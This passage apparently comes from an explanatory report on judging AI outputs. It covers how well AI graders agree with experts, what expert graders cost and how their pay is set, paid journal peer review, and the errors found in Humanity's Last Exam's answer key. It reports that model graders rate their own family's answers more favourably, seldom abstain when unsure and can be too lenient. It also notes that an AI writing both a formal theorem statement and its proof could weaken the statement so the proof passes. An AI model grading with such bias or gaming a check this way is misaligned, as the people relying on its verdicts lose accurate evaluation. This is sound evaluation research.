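Two experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70 against the experts' grades when given the reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them. A model grading without a solution has to solve the problem and judge the attempt. But the reference and marking scheme raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, and some smaller models did worse with them because they couldn't follow the reference.

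Some models were also far too lenient. Kimi K2.5 gave about two points too many out of seven, even when the researchers took the most common grade from 16 attempts. Agreement improved for several models when they first defended every possible grade and then judged those defences, but it didn't reach 0.70. With only 48 solutions, small differences between the models could be due to chance, and newer models may do better. The experts gave exactly the same grade to only 58% of the solutions.

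### Agreement with untested experts

Most studies of automated graders measure how closely they match experts. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* introduced *MedQADE*, a benchmark in which ten physicians and nine AI models judged answers to medical questions. The physicians saw a reference answer for guidance. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the physicians' majority verdict was 0.694 (kappa), compared with 0.709 for a typical physician against the majority of the other nine.

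Graders could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, but the models did so much less often than the physicians. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. If a grader guesses confidently instead of abstaining, a company won't know to send the answer to a specialist.

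Results on other exams are less encouraging. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared medical experts' judgments of 743 answers with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and found an agreement (kappa) of 0.649. The model accepted 270 answers and the experts accepted 220. A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements. Automated graders tended to check for overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors elsewhere, such as a mistake in an unnecessary extra sentence. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, found that automated grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

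Even excellent agreement with experts is weak evidence that a grader is accurate if nobody has tested the experts. Suppose the experts are right about 80 of 100 answers. A model that copied all their verdicts would agree with them every time and be right about 80 answers, while a model that was right about all 100 would agree with them only 80% of the time. A company that chose its grader by agreement would pick the less accurate model.

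Removing disagreement among the experts doesn't solve this. Lasik and colleagues gave their six experts the same 15 control items and excluded one whose verdicts stood out. The remaining five had a kappa of 0.921 on these items. The excluded expert may well have been careless, but dropping the person who disagrees most will usually raise agreement even if that person is right.

A grader may agree with experts on one kind of answer but not on another. *BenGER* (2026) tested statistically whether an automated grader could stand in for a human grader of German legal answers. With one expert's grades as the standard, the automated grader passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by AI models. The samples were small, but the result matters because AI developers mostly want to grade AI answers.

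Agreement with experts is more useful for comparing ways of using the same model. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five grading methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded answers. Using a single rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria, or having software optimise the instructions, generally did worse.

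In several cases, the single-rubric method was at least as accurate as non-experts and cost less than a thousandth as much. That is a good reason to prefer a model to a non-expert for this kind of work, provided the expert grades are sound. But these results don't show that either could find a flaw the experts had missed.

### Do models favour their own answers?

AI models often grade answers from the same model or a closely related one. In *MedQADE*, four of the five models tested on their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did. The fifth rated its own answers about 4 points less favourably. In five of six comparisons, models also gave more favourable ratings to answers from a different model in their own family.

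These differences include a grader's general leniency as well as any favouritism. A model that rates everyone's answers 10 points more favourably than its peers do will appear to favour itself by 10 points. Separating the two would require checking whether the model is more generous to its own answers than to other models'.

A model might also favour its own answers because the style is familiar. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links the preference to familiar text, not only to text from the same model family. A simpler explanation is that if a model answers wrongly because it lacks some knowledge, it still lacks that knowledge when it grades the answer. Rewriting the answer in a different style would reduce the preference for familiar text but wouldn't supply the missing knowledge.

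The bias may be small when answers are easy to check. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) compared how a Qwen model and two independent models graded 16,800 answers, and found no significant favouritism towards Qwen. The Qwen model's scores also closely matched those of a fixed-rule program, so the task left little room for preference.

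Using graders from several developers reduces favouritism, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialised grading model made on HealthBench. Three general-purpose models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% that would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. An "error" means a verdict that differs from the human label, so when several models make the same one, the label may be wrong, and a specialist would have to check the answer to find out.

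### Giving models the tests that people take

A company can test an automated grader with planted flaws, just as it would test a human grader. Because a model doesn't remember earlier runs, it can, unlike a person, grade both the intact and the altered copy of a memo without the first grade influencing the second. The company can then see directly whether each flaw lowers the score. A model can also grade hundreds of pairs in an afternoon, enough to measure d' precisely, though someone still has to create the flaws.

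*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German legal exams, tests its automated graders with three control answers for each case, none of which requires new writing: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. A grader that gives high marks to a polished solution to the wrong case must be responding to something other than whether the answer fits the case. These controls are easy, though, and a grader could pass all three and still fail to notice that an answer omits a legal authority.

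The company should also read the grader's reasons, as with people. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether models notice outdated documents and counts a finding only if the model gives the right reason. It also cites research in which automated graders accepted claims that the cited passage didn't support. To test for this, the company could replace a citation in a memo with one to a real case on the same subject that doesn't support the argument.

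Repeat grading takes little effort but catches only some problems. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave all 25 business briefs the same score for their citations. If it gave that score on every run, repeat grading would find nothing wrong. Combining repeated grades helps only a little. In *Rating Roulette*, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised Qwen 3's balanced accuracy on a set of summaries from 79.4% to 80.6%. Most of its mistakes apparently weren't random, so repeating the question didn't remove them.

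Testing is more important for models than for people because a company may use one model for all its grading. If one of 100 human graders misunderstands a point of contract law, that person will misgrade a small share of the memos, but the same error in a single model can affect every memo that involves that point. The company also needs to repeat the test when the developer updates the model, because the new version may grade differently.

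### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle avoid much of this. An author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on the author's persuasiveness or credentials, whether the author is a person or a model.

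Formal proof checking catches omissions and false citations. The proof assistant's kernel would reject a proof about multiples of 3 that left out the 3k + 2 case, and it would not accept a theorem from the literature unless someone had formally proved it. Kempe could not have completed a formal version of his four-colour argument, because one step doesn't follow. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq in 2005. A grader still has to check that the author hasn't added an unproved theorem as an axiom, but the software can list the axioms a proof uses.

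The grader also has to decide whether the formal statement means what it should. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions on any map different colours, but the formal statement has to define "neighbouring" and "map". If regions that touch at a single point counted as neighbours, a circle cut into five slices would need five colours and the theorem would be false. A definition of "map" that excluded the difficult cases would make the theorem much easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof could make such a change by accident.

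Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading a long proof, but it may require just as much knowledge of the field. A non-expert may not realise that a definition excludes the interesting cases. A project could also test graders on this by giving them a mix of correct formal statements and copies with one condition changed.

Formal checking also doesn't test whether a proof is well explained or credits the right people, which First Proof's reviewers scored separately. It is even less help with legal memos and diagnoses. A computer could check that a memo's conclusion follows from its premises, but a lawyer would still have to judge whether the memo describes the contract accurately and whether it leaves out the deciding case.

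## What does it cost to pay experts to judge rather than to give feedback?

In feedback work, a lawyer is paid to read a memo and write comments, corrections or examples that someone uses to improve answers. In evaluative work, the same lawyer is paid to give a verdict or score that someone uses to measure quality or make a decision. Evaluative work usually takes more time and more people.

First Proof's second round used experts both to give feedback and to judge. Before the organisers tested any AI system, one referee read each human solution, and some of the solutions were then revised in response. For the AI solutions, which needed a verdict, Abouzaid and colleagues used two or three referees each. One reader can be enough for feedback because the author can check a good objection and repair the step in question, whoever raised it.

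Suppose a memo omits its most important legal authority, and each lawyer who reads it has a 40% chance of noticing. A single reader will improve the memo 40% of the time, which may well be worth an hour's pay. But if that reader finds nothing, the memo could still be bad. To have a 95% chance that somebody notices the omission, a company needs six readers whose oversights are unrelated (1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95).

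Someone giving feedback on a memo can stop at the first serious fault, and the author can ignore a comment that is wrong. A grader has to read every memo to the end and apply the same standard to each, and a law firm may choose an AI model because of a wrong score. Grading doesn't improve the memo, so the score is only worth paying for if it helps someone make a better decision.

Feedback can be expensive. Each task in *GDPval* went through an average of five human reviews before OpenAI used it. But the experts revised the tasks between reviews, so each reviewer could work on a better version than the last, and the reviewers didn't have to give the same score.

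### The price of a verdict

The cost of grading one answer is roughly

hourly rate × hours per reading × number of graders + overheads

The number of graders depends on how noisy each one is. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for this. Let r be the reliability of a single grader, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between answers and not noise. The average of n such graders then has a reliability of

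n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, four graders have a reliability of 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8, a common target. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article from a Swedish business site, the recruitment company Mercor gives its experts' average pay as $111 an hour. Four graders who each spend an hour on a memo would therefore cost $444, before overheads. This is an illustration, not a price that anyone has quoted, and it changes a lot with the grader's reliability:

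| Reliability of one grader | Graders needed for 0.8 | Cost per answer | Graders needed for 0.9 | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | $1,110 | 21 | $2,331 |
| 0.5 | 4 | $444 | 9 | $999 |
| 0.7 | 2 | $222 | 4 | $444 |

In the study of simulated counselling in Japanese, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of at most 0.26. At that level it would take at least 12 experts to reach 0.8. A clearer rubric that raised reliability from 0.3 to 0.5 would save $666 per answer, so improving the rubric may be cheaper than hiring more graders.

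The formula assumes that the graders are interchangeable and that their errors are unrelated. If all four learned the same false rule, the company will have paid $444 for a score that is very consistent but wrong.

A company that only wants to compare two AI models, not judge individual memos, needs fewer graders per memo. Suppose it can pay for 120 hours of grading for each model and r is 0.5, meaning that noise and real differences between memos contribute equally to the variation. If one grader reads each of 120 memos, the variance of the model's average score is proportional to (1 + 1) / 120 ≈ 0.017. If four graders read each of 30 memos, it is proportional to (1 + 1/4) / 30 ≈ 0.042, which makes the margin of error 58% larger. Using one grader per memo is therefore better, as long as nobody relies on the score of a single memo.

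Overheads can add more than a third to the cost of grading. Suppose the company pays candidates to grade 20 test memos at an hour each, a third of the candidates pass, and everyone who passes grades 200 real memos. The test costs $2,220 per candidate, or $6,660 per grader hired, which adds $133 per memo when four graders read each one. One seeded item for every 20 real memos adds another $22 per memo. If 15% of memos need a fifth grader to settle a dispute, that adds about $17 per memo. The total is then $616 per memo, excluding the cost of writing the test.

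Twenty memos are too few to measure a grader's discrimination well. Testing each grader on 100 would raise the cost of testing from $133 to $666 per memo graded, which is more than the grading itself costs. If each grader stayed long enough to read 2,000 memos, the cost of testing would fall to $67 per memo. An organisation that keeps its graders can therefore afford thorough testing much more easily than one that recruits new graders for every project.

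### What two projects spent

GDPval's tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took a grader over an hour. With three graders, judging a piece of work uses nearly half as much expert time as producing it. At $111 an hour, the 1,980 comparisons for one AI model would cost about $220,000 if each took a separate hour. The actual cost could be lower, because graders sometimes ranked more than two pieces of work at once. OpenAI describes its experts as well paid and lists cost among the benchmark's limitations. It offers an automated grader for that reason, but doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

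First Proof's 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions. If they all worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours in total, or about 12 hours per solution. At $111 an hour, that would be nearly $1,400 per solution, excluding travel. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the payment to each referee as "modest research funding" without naming a sum. If it was well below the market rate, the referees donated much of their work, and a company that wanted the same grading would probably have to pay more.

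First Proof funded refereeing partly with donations from companies whose systems it considered testing. That is a reason to hide the systems' names from referees, as the organisers did, even if no referee would consciously favour a donor.

### Pay by field

Most public figures for experts' pay come from the companies that recruit them or from advertisements. Mercor alone has published several averages. Fortune (2026) found $86 an hour on Mercor's website in January, and the home page has since shown an "average contracted rate" of $90. Dagens PS took its $111 from Mercor's page for experts, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has put the average at around $125. The figures may cover different dates or groups of workers. At $90 an hour instead of $111, the four graders would cost $360 instead of $444.

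*The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, collects advertisements from many recruitment platforms and calculates each platform's median hourly rate. The table compares its figures for 4 December 2026 with the ranges in Mercor's advertisements, as reported by Dagens PS.

| Field | Mercor's advertised range | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $110–250 | $37 | $180 |
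| Law | $60–150 | $20 | $141 |
| Finance | $60–180 | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | not given | $30 | $110 |

The platforms hire in different countries, which explains part of the spread. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The platforms may also want different qualifications. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for AI trainers in general at $31 an hour, far below these rates for specialised work.

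Workers may earn less than advertised. Dagens PS cites a report that a company recruiting people to label data in Swedish offered €26 an hour or more, while some workers described earning close to €3. Others complain of unpaid tests and interviews that led to no work. Experts with better offers are likely to drop out if a company doesn't pay for its tests.

A client also pays more than the expert receives. Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year. Its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, which suggests that experts receive roughly 73% of what clients pay. At that share, an expert who earns $111 would cost the client about $152, and the four graders would cost about $608. This estimate is rough because Mercor published both figures itself and they may not cover the same period.

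### Do experts want more money to judge?

These rates don't show whether judging costs more per hour than writing or correcting, because one job often includes all three. Mercor's *Finance Expert is no longer accepting applications* offers investment bankers $100 to $130 an hour for work that can include building a financial model, writing a rubric, explaining the errors in an AI model's analysis, and grading its drafts. Remotive's *Pricing Economics Expert Evaluator @Mercor* advertises $80 to $120 an hour for an evaluator who scores work against a rubric and also writes feedback to improve the model.

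Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* comes closest to separating pay for judging from pay for feedback. It lists what 23 physicians reported earning for AI work and the kind of work they did. Ten only wrote prompts (questions or instructions for a model), 11 combined this with reviewing or similar work, and two did no prompt writing. Those two earned $145 and $420 an hour, which is very little evidence about the price of judging.

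The other 21 don't settle the question either. Physicians who only wrote prompts averaged about $195 an hour, compared with about $167 for those who also reviewed, but their median was lower, at $167.50 compared with $180. Three well-paid jobs on one platform, Handshake, account for the higher average. Writing prompts isn't feedback work, so even a large difference wouldn't show whether judging costs more than feedback.

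Experts might want more money to judge than to give feedback because they have to read weak answers to the end and use someone else's criteria, and they may never see anything improve as a result. Some experts also value what they learn from giving feedback. One journalist told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint republished, that critiquing AI-written news stories had improved his own writing. But experts might accept less money to judge, because choosing between two finished memos may be less tiring than explaining how to fix one.

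No published study appears to have offered comparable experts both judging and feedback work at randomly varied rates. A company could run such a study cheaply by inviting some lawyers to grade memos and others to comment on the same memos, at $80, $110 or $140 an hour, and counting how many accept. Until someone does, the safest assumption is that verdicts cost more than feedback mainly because they need more hours and more people.

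### Trials of paying journal reviewers

Journal reviewers both judge and give feedback, since their reports help an editor decide whether to publish a paper and help the authors revise it. Most reviewers are unpaid, so trials of paying them can show what difference payment makes.

*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*. For six months, the journal alternated every two weeks between its usual invitation and one that offered $250 for a review. Of the 414 people offered money, 52.7% accepted, compared with 47.8% of the 301 who weren't, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect on finished reviews was somewhat clearer. Reviewers submitted a report after 49.8% of the paid invitations and 42.2% of the unpaid ones. Paid reports also arrived after 11 days instead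 of 12.

Most of the paid reviewers would probably have written a report anyway. At the unpaid rate, the 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews, and they produced 206. The journal therefore paid $51,500 for about 31 extra reviews, or roughly $1,640 each. This estimate is very uncertain, because payment could have raised the share of invitations that led to a review by anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. At the top of that range, each extra review would still have cost over $800.

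In *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025), editors found no difference in quality between paid and unpaid reviews, but they assessed only 62% of the reviews. They also scored reviews for helpfulness, using a guide that gives 71 to 80 points to comments that help the editor reach a decision and 61 to 70 to comments that are mostly tangential. A helpful review could still miss the worst error in the paper. Nobody planted errors in the manuscripts, so the trial can't show whether payment makes reviewers more accurate.

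*Biology Open*'s 2024 pilot, which covered 20 manuscripts, changed more than the pay, because its 80 reviewers had also agreed in advance to respond quickly. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers* (2025) describes two contracts, one paying £220 per manuscript and the other £600 a quarter for up to three. If a reviewer on the second contract received only one manuscript in a quarter, that review cost £600. The pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000, of which the reviewers received £16,820. About two thirds of the money went on other things, though overheads per manuscript would presumably be lower in a larger scheme.

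The journal then made the £220 contract its normal route for new submissions. Reviewers are paid only if they deliver on time and an editor considers the review good enough. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives the results for 2025:

| | Paid, under contract | Conventional review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who accepted an invitation | 67% | 23% |
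| Accepted invitations that led to a review | 98% | 87% |
| Average working days to first decision | 5.5 | 37.7 |
| Manuscripts eventually accepted | 59% | 61% |

Editors also gave low scores to fewer of the paid reviews. These differences are much larger than in the first trial, although £220 is not much more than $250. The contract probably explains much of the difference, because the paid reviewers had already agreed to review for the journal and knew the deadline, while conventional reviewers received an unexpected request.

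The manuscripts also differed. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that the journal used conventional review for papers transferred from sister journals and for a few that none of its contracted reviewers had the expertise to review. Finding reviewers for an unusual paper takes longer whether or not the journal pays them. Gorelick, who edits the journal and helped to run the study, argues that a steady overall acceptance rate shows reviewing remained rigorous. This is weak evidence, because a journal can accept the same share of papers while choosing worse ones.

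An older trial fits the idea that paying referees mainly makes them faster. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* cites a journal where payment cut the median time to a first response from 90 days to 70, and the share of responses that took over six months from 16% to 1%. The researchers couldn't compare the quality of the reports.

Both recent payments are low compared with the rates for AI work. If a review takes five hours, a $250 payment works out to $50 an hour, less than half of Mercor's $111. People may accept less from a journal because reviewing is part of an academic career, so a company can't assume they would grade AI answers for the same pay.

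### What cheap checking can miss

Humanity's Last Exam shows what can happen when reviewers have little time. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released this test for AI models in 2025. Its 2,500 very difficult academic questions have short or multiple-choice answers, so software can grade models against an answer key. But experts first had to write that key, and other experts had to judge whether it was right.

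Question writers competed for $500,000 in prizes. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. At $111 an hour, a five-minute review costs $9.25, and reviewing all 2,500 questions once costs about $23,000. Having four experts spend an hour on each question would cost $1.11 million. These costs help explain the time limit, but many of the questions were meant to be hard for specialists, who could hardly confirm the answers in five minutes.

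This exam also needed more checking than most because of how the organisers selected questions. They passed a question on to reviewers only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer, so a question with a wrong official answer could get through because the models answered it correctly. The organisers logged about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 got through. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and 2% of them had a wrong official answer that no model matched. All 1,400 of these would get through, and the filter would raise their share from 2% of the questions submitted to about 11% of those that reached reviewers.

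In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It searched the scientific literature with an AI system, had human experts check a sample of the results, and concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which survive for about a millisecond, and that it is predicted to be a solid, not a gas.

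The exam's maintainers commissioned their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in the disputed area and about 15% in a sample of the whole public exam. The maintainers considered this similar to the disagreement found in other difficult benchmarks and announced a version that they would keep revising.

Neither 18% nor 29% is necessarily the share of wrong answers, because an expert who disagrees with an answer may be wrong, and so may a paper that contradicts it. If 18% were wrong, a model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score about 82%. A model could score higher only by repeating some of the key's mistakes. Developers who compare leading models by a few percentage points would then have good reason to pay for more than five minutes of expert review.

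### What the pay rewards

Paying for more time doesn't guarantee that graders will use it well. A grader paid $111 an hour who spends two hours on a memo that needs only one earns twice as much, and the company can't easily tell whether that person is careful or slow. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint, Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, which some have been caught doing. Such software can show how long a memo was open, but not whether the grader followed its argument.

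A fixed price per memo has the opposite effect. At $111 a memo, someone who reads for an hour earns $111 an hour, and someone who skims for 20 minutes earns $333 an hour. *Biology Open* discourages this by refusing to pay for poor reviews. Its editors can recognise a lazy report, but they may not notice when a reviewer has missed a subtle flaw, because they would have to find the flaw themselves.

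Paying graders to agree instead can discourage them from reporting flaws that others miss, although a company can measure agreement without knowing the correct verdict. Suppose graders receive a $20 bonus when they match the majority. A lawyer is nearly certain that a memo is bad but expects an 80% chance that most of the others will pass it. Passing it earns an expected $16, compared with $4 for failing it. The lawyer would earn more by guessing what colleagues will say than by reporting the flaw, and a mathematician who found the gap in Kempe's proof would have had the same problem. Prelec's truth serum avoids rewarding mere conformity only under assumptions that may not hold in a small panel.

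Feedback is easier to reward than grading, because authors can often recognise a good correction. A company could pay for each correction that the author accepts, but it would need to pay more for serious ones, or experts would send many trivial ones. Paying graders for each fault would give them a reason to find fault with good answers.

Companies can tie graders' pay to seeded items, as long as some of the seeds are valid answers. If only flawed seeds earned a bonus, graders would earn the most by rejecting everything. Even with both kinds, the bonus may need to be very large. Suppose one memo in 20 is a seed, and an extra half hour of reading raises the chance of judging it correctly from 60% to 90%. The grader can't tell which memos are seeds, so the extra half hour raises the chance of earning a bonus by only 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 percentage points per memo. A grader who cared only about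 money and could earn $111 an hour elsewhere, or $55.50 per half hour, would need a bonus of $55.50 / 0.015 = $3,700 per correctly judged seed to make the extra reading worthwhile.

Many experts will read carefully for much less than a $3,700 bonus, because they take pride in their work or want to be hired again. The prospect of future work also costs the company less than the bonus. A grader who expects another year of well-paid work has a lot to lose by failing several seeds, unlike someone hired for a single afternoon.
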